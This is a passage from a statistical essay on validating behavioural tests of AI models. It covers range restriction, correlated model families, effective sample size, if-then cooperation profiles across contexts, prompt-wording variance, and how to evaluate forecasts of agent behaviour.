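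The correction also depends heavily on $u$, which personnel researchers often had to guess, and Sackett and colleagues argue that they guessed badly. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60 per cent of what it was among applicants, so $u$ is .60 and $U$ is 1.67. But most validity studies test people whom the firm has already hired by some other method. The range of test scores then narrows only to the extent that the other method correlates with the test. Even if the two correlate at .50 and the firm hires the top 30 per cent by the other method, $u$ is .90.

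A 2003 meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests in Europe covered 120 studies but had values of $U$ for only 20, with an average of 1.61. The analysts applied a correction based on that average to all 120, although 78 per cent of them had tested people already in the job. This correction and an adjustment for unreliable performance ratings together raised the average validity from .29 to .62.

About half of those 20 values were calculated rather than measured. The analysts had worked them out from the share of applicants hired, assuming that firms hired on test scores alone. Sackett and colleagues show the weakness of this method with data from 174 American colleges, which offered places to 62 per cent of applicants on average. If the colleges had selected on the SAT admission test alone, $U$ would have been 1.54, but it was 1.2 because they also consider other things.

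The 1998 validity estimate of .51 for cognitive ability used a $u$ of .67, where $u$ is the standard deviation of test scores among people hired divided by that among applicants. A later set of 264 studies with similar procedures gave a $u$ of .94. Correcting an observed correlation of .30 for range restriction gives .43 with the first value and .32 with the second.

Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving a correlation uncorrected when no sound estimate of $u$ exists, and accepting that it may be slightly too low. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the resulting ranking of selection methods flawed and misleading, since one test may look better than another only because employees varied more on it. This is a fair objection to comparing uncorrected correlations for different tests, but the values of $u$ are still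 missing. Sackett's team had already told earlier critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they endorse correction when researchers have the information it requires.

### Which models make up the full population?

A firm correcting a correlation for restricted range can use its job applicants as the reference population. AI models have no applicant pool, so a researcher must first decide which models the corrected correlation should describe. These could be all the models on a public leaderboard, the ones on sale, the ones a particular firm can afford, or next year's releases.

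The corrected correlation depends on the population of models it is corrected for. Suppose the models in a study have a standard deviation of 2 tokens in the game and a correlation of .29 between game and work. If the standard deviation is 5 tokens among all open-weight models, the corrected correlation for that population is .60. If it is 2.5 tokens among the models a firm could afford, the correlation for that firm is .35. Both corrections are arithmetically sound, but only the second is useful to the firm. If a researcher reports the slope, the scatter around it and the standard deviation of the scores, each buyer can work out the correlation for their own shortlist.

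Leaderboards include whichever models people chose to test, so they don't define which models should count. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which listed 548 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks analysed, mainly because three of the four tests that imitate paid work had been run on few models. Zhu limits his conclusions to those 96. Correcting a correlation to account for the other 452 would require knowing how they came to be excluded.

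Developers also train many versions of their models, test them in many ways and release a few, usually without publishing the scores of the rest. A developer that gave the game to every version before choosing which to release could calculate $u$ for its own models, but an outside researcher could not.

### When the sign changes

The restriction formula can shrink a correlation but never change its sign, whereas using a different set of models can reverse it. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, an online table of open-weight models. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories) had a rank correlation of about +.50. In a subset of 188 models with more detailed public scores, the correlation was −.64.

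| Models | Number | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | about +.50 |
| Subset with detailed scores | 188 | −.64 |
| Subset, 14–35 billion parameters | 111 | −.68 |
| Subset, more than 35 billion parameters | 50 | −.30 |

Someone who picked a mid-sized model from the subset for its mathematics would tend to get one that was worse at reasoning about stories. The two scores also make a poor combined index in this subset. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at $\rho$, the highest correlation that a weighted average can have with both is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is .87 when $\rho$ is +.50 and .42 when it is −.64.

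Model size explains only part of the reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute it to size in their introduction. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, so mixing sizes raises the correlation. But when Sha and Zhao held size constant, the correlation was still +.32 among the 3,502 models whose size they knew, and −.63 in the subset. They suspect that how models entered the subset, which over-represents well-known ones, or how developers trained them also played a part.

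Selection can have this effect on its own. Suppose two scores correlate at +.50, and a list includes only the top tenth of models by the sum of the two. When both scores are standardised, the variance of their sum is 3 and the variance of their difference is 1. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the top tenth cuts the variance of the sum to about 0.51 and leaves that of the difference unchanged. Since the two measures are equally variable, their correlation is

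$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x+y)-\mathrm{Var}(x-y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x+y)+\mathrm{Var}(x-y)}=\frac{0.51-1}{0.51+1}=-.33$$

The correlation changes sign because a model with a mediocre score on one test needs an excellent score on the other to make the list. A developer could create the same pattern by releasing the versions with the best combined results in a public goods game and a pilot job. Anyone who later studied only the released versions would find that those that were more generous in the game behaved worse at work, even though the game had helped the developer choose which versions to release.

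Some correlations vary much less between groups of models. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, correlated at .96 across the leaderboard and between .88 and .97 in the seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao checked. Researchers have to test each pair of measures to find out whether its correlation holds in another set of models.

### Where models agree and where they differ

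The range of scores is narrower for some behaviours than for others. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies, in 51,906 trials. The models differed little in how well they did at coordination (where players gain by matching each other's choices) and strategic depth (working out how far ahead others are thinking). The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was .06 for coordination and .11 for strategic depth.

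Cooperation, by contrast, varied widely between models. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but the ratio is so large largely because the lower rate is close to zero. The gap of 70 percentage points is a better guide to the range available to a cooperation test.

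If coordination scores had little correlation with teamwork among these 25 models, that would be weak evidence that coordination doesn't matter for teamwork, because the models hardly differ in coordination. Measurement error would lower the correlation further. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, error makes up 2 per cent of the observed variance. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, error makes up 36 per cent, which lowers any correlation by a fifth.

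The models on a shortlist can differ very little, even in cooperation. Affonso's four frontier Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, so a buyer choosing among them would learn almost nothing from their overall rates.

The choice of situation can restore differences between similar models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are about 15 points apart in their overall cooperation rates, but 57 points apart in the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round, while Gemini, which had started at 87 per cent, never did. A test meant to separate similar models should therefore include such situations, provided that the later work includes them too.

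Ability scores have also bunched together at the top. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was .72, and each extra point on the coding test went with about half a point on the science test. But the top five coding models were only 1.3 points apart, so the trend predicts a difference of 0.7 points in science between the first and the fifth. Science scores typically differ from the trend by about 8 points, and those of these five models span 9.1 points. The figures are rough because most of the scores come from the developers, but they show that a strong correlation across a wide range of models can be of almost no help in choosing among the leaders.

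### Eight models and forty-one

Few models also make a correlation imprecise, however widely they differ. The usual method for calculating an interval, which the statistician R. A. Fisher devised, first converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad SE(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = .70$, Fisher's $z$ is .867. With 8 models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{5} = .447$, so the 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from −.009 to 1.744. The corresponding interval for $r$ is −.01 to .94. With 41 models, it is .50 to .83.

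| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of .70 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.48 to .98 |
| 8 | −.01 to .94 |
| 16 | .31 to .89 |
| 25 | .42 to .86 |
| 41 | .50 to .83 |
| 100 | .58 to .79 |

A correlation of .70 across eight models is compatible with both a useless test and a nearly perfect one. Weaker correlations require far more models to exclude zero. A game with an observed validity of .30, about the level of a good test for human applicants, would need 44.

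Correlations from small studies also tend to be overstated when only significant results get attention. With eight models, a correlation must reach about .71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation is .30, roughly one study in ten will reach that threshold by chance, and those studies' estimates will be more than twice the true value.

A single unusual model can produce such a result. If seven models' game and work scores are uncorrelated, adding one weak model that scores four standard deviations below their average on both measures raises the correlation from zero to .70. That correlation comes entirely from the weak model being bad at both tasks, which a buyer probably knew, and it doesn't help in choosing among the other seven. The small models in Kumar and colleagues' study that picked numbers near 10 whatever the rules could have this effect. Plotting the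 points and recalculating the correlation without each model in turn would reveal it.

Correcting for a narrow range does not make up for a small sample. A correlation of .29 from 20 models has an interval from −.17 to .65. If $u$ is known to be .40, the correction raises the estimate to .60 but widens the interval to between −.41 and .91. Using a guessed value of $u$ would add more uncertainty.

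### Models with common origins

Fisher's formula assumes that each model is an independent draw from the population, but AI models share origins. Developers reuse data and training methods from one release to the next, and other firms adapt their open-weight models for their own products. Some developers train new models on the output of existing ones. Even competing models with no direct connection are trained on much of the same public text. If eight models are light adaptations of one base model and inherit its behaviour both in the game and at work, they provide little more evidence than the base model alone.

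Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They compared over 350 models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task of rating job applicants' CVs. Counting only questions that both models in a pair got wrong excludes agreement that comes from knowing the right answer. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 of the models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked randomly from the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

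Common origins explain some of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. The strong models from rival companies on a typical shortlist may therefore be less independent than they appear. On Helm, a Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

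One third is a low baseline because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a higher one. For each pair among 38 models, they used the errors of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. On a scale where 0 is this chance rate and 1 is complete agreement, pairs still scored above 0 on average. Part of this excess probably arises because the same questions are hard for most models.

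They also looked for a way to recognise related models without knowing their history. They compressed pairs of open-ended answers together, as a zip program does, to measure how much structure the texts shared beyond the characters they used. Shared failure was .167 for the most similar pairs by this measure and .086 for the least similar. It did not rise with similarity of meaning. Researchers could use a check like this to avoid filling a study with near-copies, though it has not been tried on cooperation.

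The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. Kim and colleagues' 349 models form 60,726 pairs, and their standard errors are so small, about .001, that the regression seems to have treated the pairs as independent. If it did, their estimates for company and architecture are less certain than they appear.

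Including near-copies of the same model can change a study's conclusion. Zhu's 96 configurations came from 89 base models. He measured how much the main dimension of difference among models weakened once he allowed for release date, and had decided in advance to count a drop of 15 percentage points as substantial. The drop was 14.9 points with all 96 configurations and 24.1 with one row per base model, so the seven extra rows changed whether it counted as substantial. The two results don't really conflict, though, because the interval for the first runs from −5.3 to 32.7.

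Release date can create a correlation between scores. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half the variance in models' positions on the main dimension. If game and work scores each correlate at .70 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at $.70 \times .70 = .49$ across models of different ages and at zero among models released together. A buyer usually chooses among models of about the same age.

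A single adjustment for release date might not be enough when comparing how often models cooperate. In Affonso's study, the cooperation rate among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3, while among OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the fall among OpenAI's models may be due to size as much as release date.

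Shared errors can also distort the criterion when an AI judge scores the work. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. If models related to the judge also play the game similarly, game scores will seem to predict good work when they partly predict similarity to the judge.

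### The effective number of models

The effective number of models expresses how many independent models would carry as much information as the related ones in a study. The simplest version concerns an average and uses the design effect again, with related models in place of records from one model. If the cooperation scores of any two of $n$ models correlate at $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

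$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With $\rho = .20$, 8 models count as 3.3 and 41 models count as $41/9 = 4.6$. No number of models could count as more than $1/\rho = 5$. If all current models have learned from the same text to be polite and generous, testing more of them will not show how cooperative a model trained on something else would be.

Putting 4.6 into Fisher's formula would be a mistake. A correlation depends on how far each model's scores are from the average, so an influence that raises every model's score by the same amount drops out. If all 41 models were equally related to one another, the correlation between game and work would be as precise as with 41 independent models, but it would describe only differences among models with that common background.

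A correlation loses precision when some models are more closely related than others, as they are within families. Suppose the models fall into unrelated families of $m$ members each, and two members of a family correlate at $\rho_x$ in the game and $\rho_y$ at work. As a rough guide, most accurate when game and work are weakly related,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

With 40 models in eight families of five, and a within-family correlation of .80 on each measure, the effective number of models is $40/3.56$, or about 11. An observed correlation of .70 then has an interval from about .17 to .92, compared with .50 to .83 for 40 independent models. The 40 models would count as eight if family members were identical on both measures, and as 40 if they resembled one another in the game but not at all at work.

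The right values of $\rho$ are hard to find. The 60 per cent in Kim and colleagues' study is a rate of agreement on wrong answers to exam questions, so it can't be used as a correlation between models' cooperation scores. The values also differ from one family to another. Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, and the four frontier Anthropic models in his study cooperated at nearly identical rates. But the company's two cheaper Haiku models cooperated only 39 to 40 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, about three quarters of the range across all the models tested. A single $\rho$ for models from the same developer would therefore overstate the similarity among OpenAI's models and understate it among the frontier Anthropic models.

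A researcher can avoid choosing a value by resampling whole families, the way Tieman and Markou resampled models. With only eight families, the resulting interval will be unreliable. More versions from the same developers would help little. New families would add information even if the total number of models fell; under the example's assumptions, 20 unrelated models would give a more precise validity coefficient than 40 models from eight families.

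## How to design a study that predicts one model across contexts

A study that predicts one model's behaviour across contexts uses those contexts as its data points, so a shortage of comparable models does not limit it. A laboratory can create as many contexts as it has the resources to run. The main difficulty is choosing them well, because the predictions will hold only for situations like those tested.

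### If-then profiles

Personality psychologists spent decades looking for people who keep the same rank across situations, such as children who are the most honest both in class and at play. They found only weak consistency, and many responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that averaging discards predictable variation between situations. They compared these averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages could not forecast the weather. In their theory, each person has a stable pattern of the form "if situation A, then behaviour X, but if situation B, then behaviour Y".

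Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, to remove the effects that a situation had on all of them. They then built two profiles per child from separate sets of episodes and correlated the two across the five situations.

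If the remaining variation were chance, these correlations would average zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. A second child was at their most aggressive when peers were friendly.

Prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to cooperation, had the least stable profiles. This could be because children's prosocial talk depends little on these five situations, or because the observers saw too few episodes to measure it well. They could record only what happened that summer, but a laboratory can rerun a model in each situation until chance hardly affects the profile.

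### A cooperation profile for one model

Suppose an agent shares a computing budget with a partner, and a laboratory measures how often the agent uses no more than its fair share. The laboratory varies whether the partner has kept to its share and whether the stakes are low or high. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| Partner's conduct | Stakes | Agent A spends fairly | Agent B spends fairly | Share of test contexts | Share of new work |
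|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Low | 90% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Fair | High | 80% | 65% | 25% | 20% |
| Overspends | Low | 60% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Overspends | High | 20% | 65% | 25% | 50% |

Both agents have an overall cooperation score of 62.5 per cent. A forecast based on that score alone is 62.5 per cent for every context, because the score is a constant within each agent. To forecast the new work, the firm multiplies each rate in the profile by the share of work it applies to:

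$$.10\times.90+.20\times.80+.20\times.60+.50\times.20=.47$$

Agent A should therefore spend fairly in 47 per cent of cases, well below its overall score. The same calculation for agent B gives 63.5 per cent.

Agent A's profile also shows why the laboratory should test combinations of features. High stakes lower its rate by 10 points when the partner is fair and by 40 points when the partner overspends. If the laboratory estimated the average effect of each feature and added the two, it would predict a rate of 27.5 per cent for high stakes with an overspending partner, but the actual rate is 20 per cent.

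The forecast depends on the rate for each combination staying the same in the new work. If the new work also involves three partners instead of one, the profile gives no reason to expect the same rates.

### Defining and sampling the contexts

The first step is to list the situations the agent will meet in deployment and how common each one is. Mischel and Shoda advise against defining situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking, as earlier studies had done, because a finding about woodworking applies only to woodworking. They asked children and staff to describe campers they knew well and collected the conditions attached to those descriptions. The features that stood out were whether an encounter was friendly or hostile and whether the other person was an adult or a child, both of which apply across many activities.

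For an agent, "data cleaning" and "report writing" are settings, like woodworking and the dining hall. In either job, the agent may have a partner that has overspent or a deadline an hour away. A firm could look for such features in incident reports, or ask the staff who supervise its agents when things tend to go wrong.

The second step is to draw a sample of contexts. Drawing them at random from the firm's own work supports conclusions about that work, rather than only about the kind of scenario a researcher invents. But random sampling can miss rare, important cases. If an overspending partner and high stakes coincide in 2 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 50 jobs has a 36 per cent chance of containing none. The laboratory can instead draw a fixed number of contexts of each type and weight the results by how common each type is, as in the forecast above. Firms with records of past use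 can also replay real conversations.

### Predictors that vary inside one model

In a cooperation game, a researcher can vary the payoffs, the framing, the partner's conduct, the stakes and the length of the interaction.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, varied the payoffs of a three-player public goods game. In each round a player either contributed 10 units or kept them, and the researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. A player who contributed therefore lost 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units after receiving its share of the return. The players knew that the game would last ten rounds, and the models shifted towards keeping their units near the end, so the round number is also a predictor.

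Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, in which five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They multiplied every penalty in the game by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. According to standard game theory, this should not affect how the models play, because every comparison between outcomes stays the same. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated 27 per cent of the time at one scale and 91 per cent at another. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate ranged from 37 to 45 per cent.

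Chance alone would produce some gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large that gap would be. All five models' actual gaps were significantly larger. The researchers conclude that a cooperation rate is not a fixed trait of a model.

Another model's results would have predicted these changes poorly. Across the ten scales, cooperation rates were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models. The average of all five models moved by only 15 points, while three of the models each moved by more than that.

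The effect of one predictor can also depend on another. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When told it was cooperative, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 points less at the two smallest penalty scales and 21 points more at the larger ones. A laboratory that tested only tiny penalties would have predicted the wrong direction for the instruction's effect at larger ones. Qwen3 235B cooperated much less under the "cooperative" instruction at every scale. The researchers do not know why. One possible reason is that the game was set in a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" might mean helping the police.

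When a model plays a copy of itself, the partner's moves depend partly on the model's own earlier moves, so the researcher does not control them. With a scripted partner, such as one that overspends from the third round on, the researcher can choose the behaviour the model faces.

The game can serve as a predictor if the laboratory builds a version to match each work context. Close matching seems worthwhile because, in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, answers about a specific task correlated with behaviour at +.67 for honesty, +.47 for flattery and +.22 for risk-taking, while broad personality traits reached +.07 at most. In that study, the answers and the behaviour came from the same conversation, so a study meant to forecast deployment should have the model play the game and do the work in separate runs.

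### Chance, wording and response to context

Once the laboratory has its contexts, it must decide how often to run each one. This depends on why the model's behaviour varies. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write a person's behaviour as a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise. Language models need a further term, because they can also react to wording that should make no difference. Let $y_{cvk}$ be the result of run $k$ with wording $v$ of context $c$:

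$$y_{cvk}=\mu+s_c+w_{cv}+\varepsilon_{cvk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average, $s_c$ is its response to the context, $w_{cv}$ is the effect of the particular wording, and $\varepsilon_{cvk}$ is the chance difference between runs. Only $s_c$ belongs in an if-then profile.

Random variation in a model's answers can look like a response to context. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) wrote five scenarios for each trait description. Across eight models, the answers split three to two for 51.9 per cent of the agreeableness descriptions, which the researchers took as a sign that behaviour depends on the situation. It may well, but five coin tosses split three to two 62.5 per cent of the time. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by running the same scenario repeatedly, because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, they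 cannot calculate the noise from one run per condition.

Chance variation differs from task to task. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that models gave exactly the same answer to a repeated questionnaire item 70.5 per cent of the time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) covers 12,000 outputs from a creative task and attributes 10.6 to 33.7 per cent of the variance to differences between runs with the same model and prompt. That share may include the effects of unannounced changes to the model or its servers.

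The most detailed evidence on the effect of wording comes from Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 small open-weight models a personality questionnaire to answer as one of five invented people. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of the prompt's four parts: the description of the person, the instructions, the question and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. Combining these gave 625 prompts with the same meaning for every person and question. The answers to two such prompts differed on average by half a point to a full point on a five-point scale.

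In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the question or the person's description did. For many questions, these four kinds of irrelevant change together explained more of the variation in answers than which person was described. This was still true of some questions in the largest models, which had 14 billion parameters. Some very small models hardly reacted to a change because they failed to process that part of the prompt, so low sensitivity was not always a good sign.

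These results may not carry over to large models in practical use. Schwager and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and read the answers from the probabilities of the first symbol, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. Wording also mattered less in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three common ways of prompting and found that they added little variance relative to other sources. A laboratory should therefore measure the effect of wording in its own task.

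Researchers cannot always tell whether a change is irrelevant. Han and colleagues could not tell whether their models responded to small penalties or to the decimals used to write them. A study could separate the two by writing the same sum as "10 cents" and as "$0.10". Different wordings of a prompt must also be equivalent, which for Messing means keeping the same task, content, answer format and scoring. The Arabic and Chinese versions of Han and colleagues' game are not equivalent to the other versions by that standard, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward.

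Which wordings to test depends on how the model will be deployed. If a firm gives its agents one fixed set of instructions, the laboratory should use exactly that text. If thousands of customers will write their own instructions, the laboratory should sample many versions and average the results. Schwager and colleagues suggest such averaging but did not test whether it makes predictions more accurate.

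### Why more runs are not enough

Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate how often an agent spends fairly across all its work. It samples $C$ contexts at random, writes $V$ versions of each and runs every version $K$ times. If the effects are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{CV}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{CVK}$$

More runs of each version raise $K$, which appears only in the last term. The first term shrinks only when the laboratory adds contexts.

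For example, an agent might spend fairly in 60 per cent of runs overall, with a variance of .04 due to context, .01 due to wording and .19 due to chance.

| Contexts | Wordings of each | Runs of each wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 200 | .077 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 2,000 | .071 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 2,000 | .066 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 200 | .047 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | .035 |
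| 100 | 5 | 4 | 2,000 | .023 |

With only ten contexts, increasing the number of runs from 200 to 2,000 hardly improves the estimate. Spreading the original 200 runs over 40 contexts improves it far more. Running 200 contexts once each gives the most precise estimate for 200 runs, but then the laboratory cannot separate chance from the agent's response to any one context. For an if-then profile, a few runs in each of many contexts is a better compromise.

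The formula also assumes that wording affects each context separately. If one phrase in the instructions makes the agent stingier in every context, adding contexts will not remove the effect. The laboratory will notice the effect only by changing the phrase.

Published studies also suggest that repeating runs has limited benefit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the share of variation in a single model's coding results that lies between tasks rather than between runs, and found values from .59 to .95. If the tasks are a random sample, even unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error of a one-run study by only 23 per cent when the share is .59 and 3 per cent when it is .95. In a study of which brands models recommend, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports a reliability of .84 for a single run of each question and .96 for the average of five, so a sixth run would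 add little.

### Contexts come in groups

Contexts can be related to one another, just as models can. If an agent does ten jobs for each of four customers, jobs for the same customer share that customer's budget, instructions and habits. If any two jobs for the same customer correlate at .30, the design effect is $1+9\times.30=3.7$, and the 40 jobs carry as much information about the agent's average as roughly 11 unrelated ones.

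Groups can also distort a correlation within one model. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) tested whether a language model's internal representation of a question shows which questions are worth passing to a larger model. The questions, in 15 African languages, asked whether one sentence follows from another. One statistic measured how much the vectors representing the parts of a sentence differ in direction. Its correlation with how much the larger model raised the probability of the correct answer was +.296 across all 9,000 questions, but only +.061 within languages.

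Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between languages. About 76 per cent of the variance in the statistic was between languages, so it mainly indicated which language a question was in. Pooling can also hide a relation. A second statistic, which measures how many dimensions the representation uses, had a correlation of −.009 when pooled but −.127 within languages, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled figures would have kept the wrong statistic.

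Groups also affect the margin of error. Ogunade found a difference of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy between two models. When he resampled individual questions, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.9 to 3.5 points, which suggests a real difference. When he resampled whole languages first, it ran from −3.5 to 8.3. The second interval is the relevant one for judging which model is better in African languages generally.

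The rounds of a game form a group, because each move depends on earlier ones. Han and colleagues recorded 200,000 decisions in 10,000 games, and they resampled whole games rather than single decisions. Their contexts also fall into five language groups. Within every model, the effect of the payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, so even 10,000 games give limited evidence about a sixth language.

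### Predicting contexts left out of the fit

The laboratory can now fit a forecast on some contexts and test it on others. For the shared budget, a suitable equation is

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=\beta_0+\beta_1 O_c+\beta_2 H_c+\beta_3 O_cH_c+\beta_4 g_c$$

where $p_c$ is the chance that the agent spends fairly in context $c$. $O_c$ is 1 if the partner overspends and 0 otherwise, $H_c$ is 1 if the stakes are high, and $g_c$ is the agent's average contribution in the matching game. The logarithm on the left keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 per cent, and $\beta_3$ allows high stakes to matter more when the partner overspends.

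With 40 contexts, the laboratory could fit the equation on 30, forecast the other 10, and rotate until it has forecast each context once. It should then repeat this without $g_c$. If the errors are no larger without it, the game adds nothing to what anyone could learn by checking the stakes and the partner's record. This can happen even when the game correlates well with work across contexts.

The study should hold out whole groups of contexts, such as all the jobs from one customer. If jobs from the same customer appear on both sides of the split, the equation can predict well by fitting that customer's habits. Ogunade took the 11 languages in which the small model did better than guessing, and tested his prediction rule on each one after fitting it on the other ten. The two sides were still linked, because the benchmark consists of translations and the rule had already been fitted on the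 same questions in other languages.

### Correlation or error in predicted rates

Suppose the laboratory tests agent A in four new contexts, observes the rates in the earlier table, and has three forecasts to compare.

| | Fair partner, low stakes | Fair partner, high stakes | Overspending partner, low stakes | Overspending partner, high stakes | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
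| Observed | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% | | |
| Forecast 1 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.00 | 20 points |
| Forecast 2 | 85% | 85% | 50% | 30% | .96 | 7.5 points |
| Forecast 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | undefined | 22.5 points |

Forecast 1 has a perfect correlation but is 20 points too low in every context. It is good enough for a supervisor who can watch only a few contexts and wants to start with the worst. A firm needs accurate rates if it lets an agent work alone only where the agent spends fairly at least 75 per cent of the time. If the firm used forecast 1, it would wrongly exclude both contexts with a fair partner.

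When the level matters, the laboratory should report calibration, meaning whether the agent spends fairly in about 80 per cent of the cases for which the forecast was 80 per cent. Calibration alone is not enough, because forecast 3 is perfectly calibrated in this mix of contexts but does not distinguish between them. The average error reveals both poor calibration and failure to distinguish contexts. It also depends less than a correlation on how varied the test contexts are. If an agent spends fairly between 78 and 82 per cent of the time in every context, a constant forecast of 80 per cent is never wrong by more than two percentage points, but its correlation with the observed rates is undefined.

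The prediction error should be compared with two baselines. The first is the error from using the agent's overall rate for every context. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind for failures. The paper predicts which combinations of familiar concepts a model will get wrong, such as a known fact in a particular language. It bases each prediction on how similar the model's internal representations of the two concepts are, without testing the combination itself. If a model fails on 30 per cent of combinations, a random list of predicted failures will be right about 30 per cent of the time, so the paper compares its rankings with the model's overall failure rate.

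The other is the error that even a perfect forecast would show, because the laboratory estimates the observed rates from a limited number of runs. With 20 runs and a true rate of 60 per cent, the observed rate typically misses the true one by about 11 points. If the root-mean-square difference between forecasts and observed rates is 15 points, the forecasts miss the true rates by about $\sqrt{15^2-11^2}=10$ points.

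If a forecast will guide a choice, the laboratory can also measure how much the forecast improves that choice. Ogunade's second statistic had a within-language correlation with a $p$-value below $10^{-31}$, but his internal statistics helped little when he used them to decide which 60 per cent of questions to pass to the larger model. Choosing by the small model's own confidence gave an accuracy of 54.3 per cent, and adding the statistics raised it to 54.5. Choosing at random gave 51.9 per cent, and perfect choices would have given 68.8.

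## A test on real releases: simulating deployment before launch

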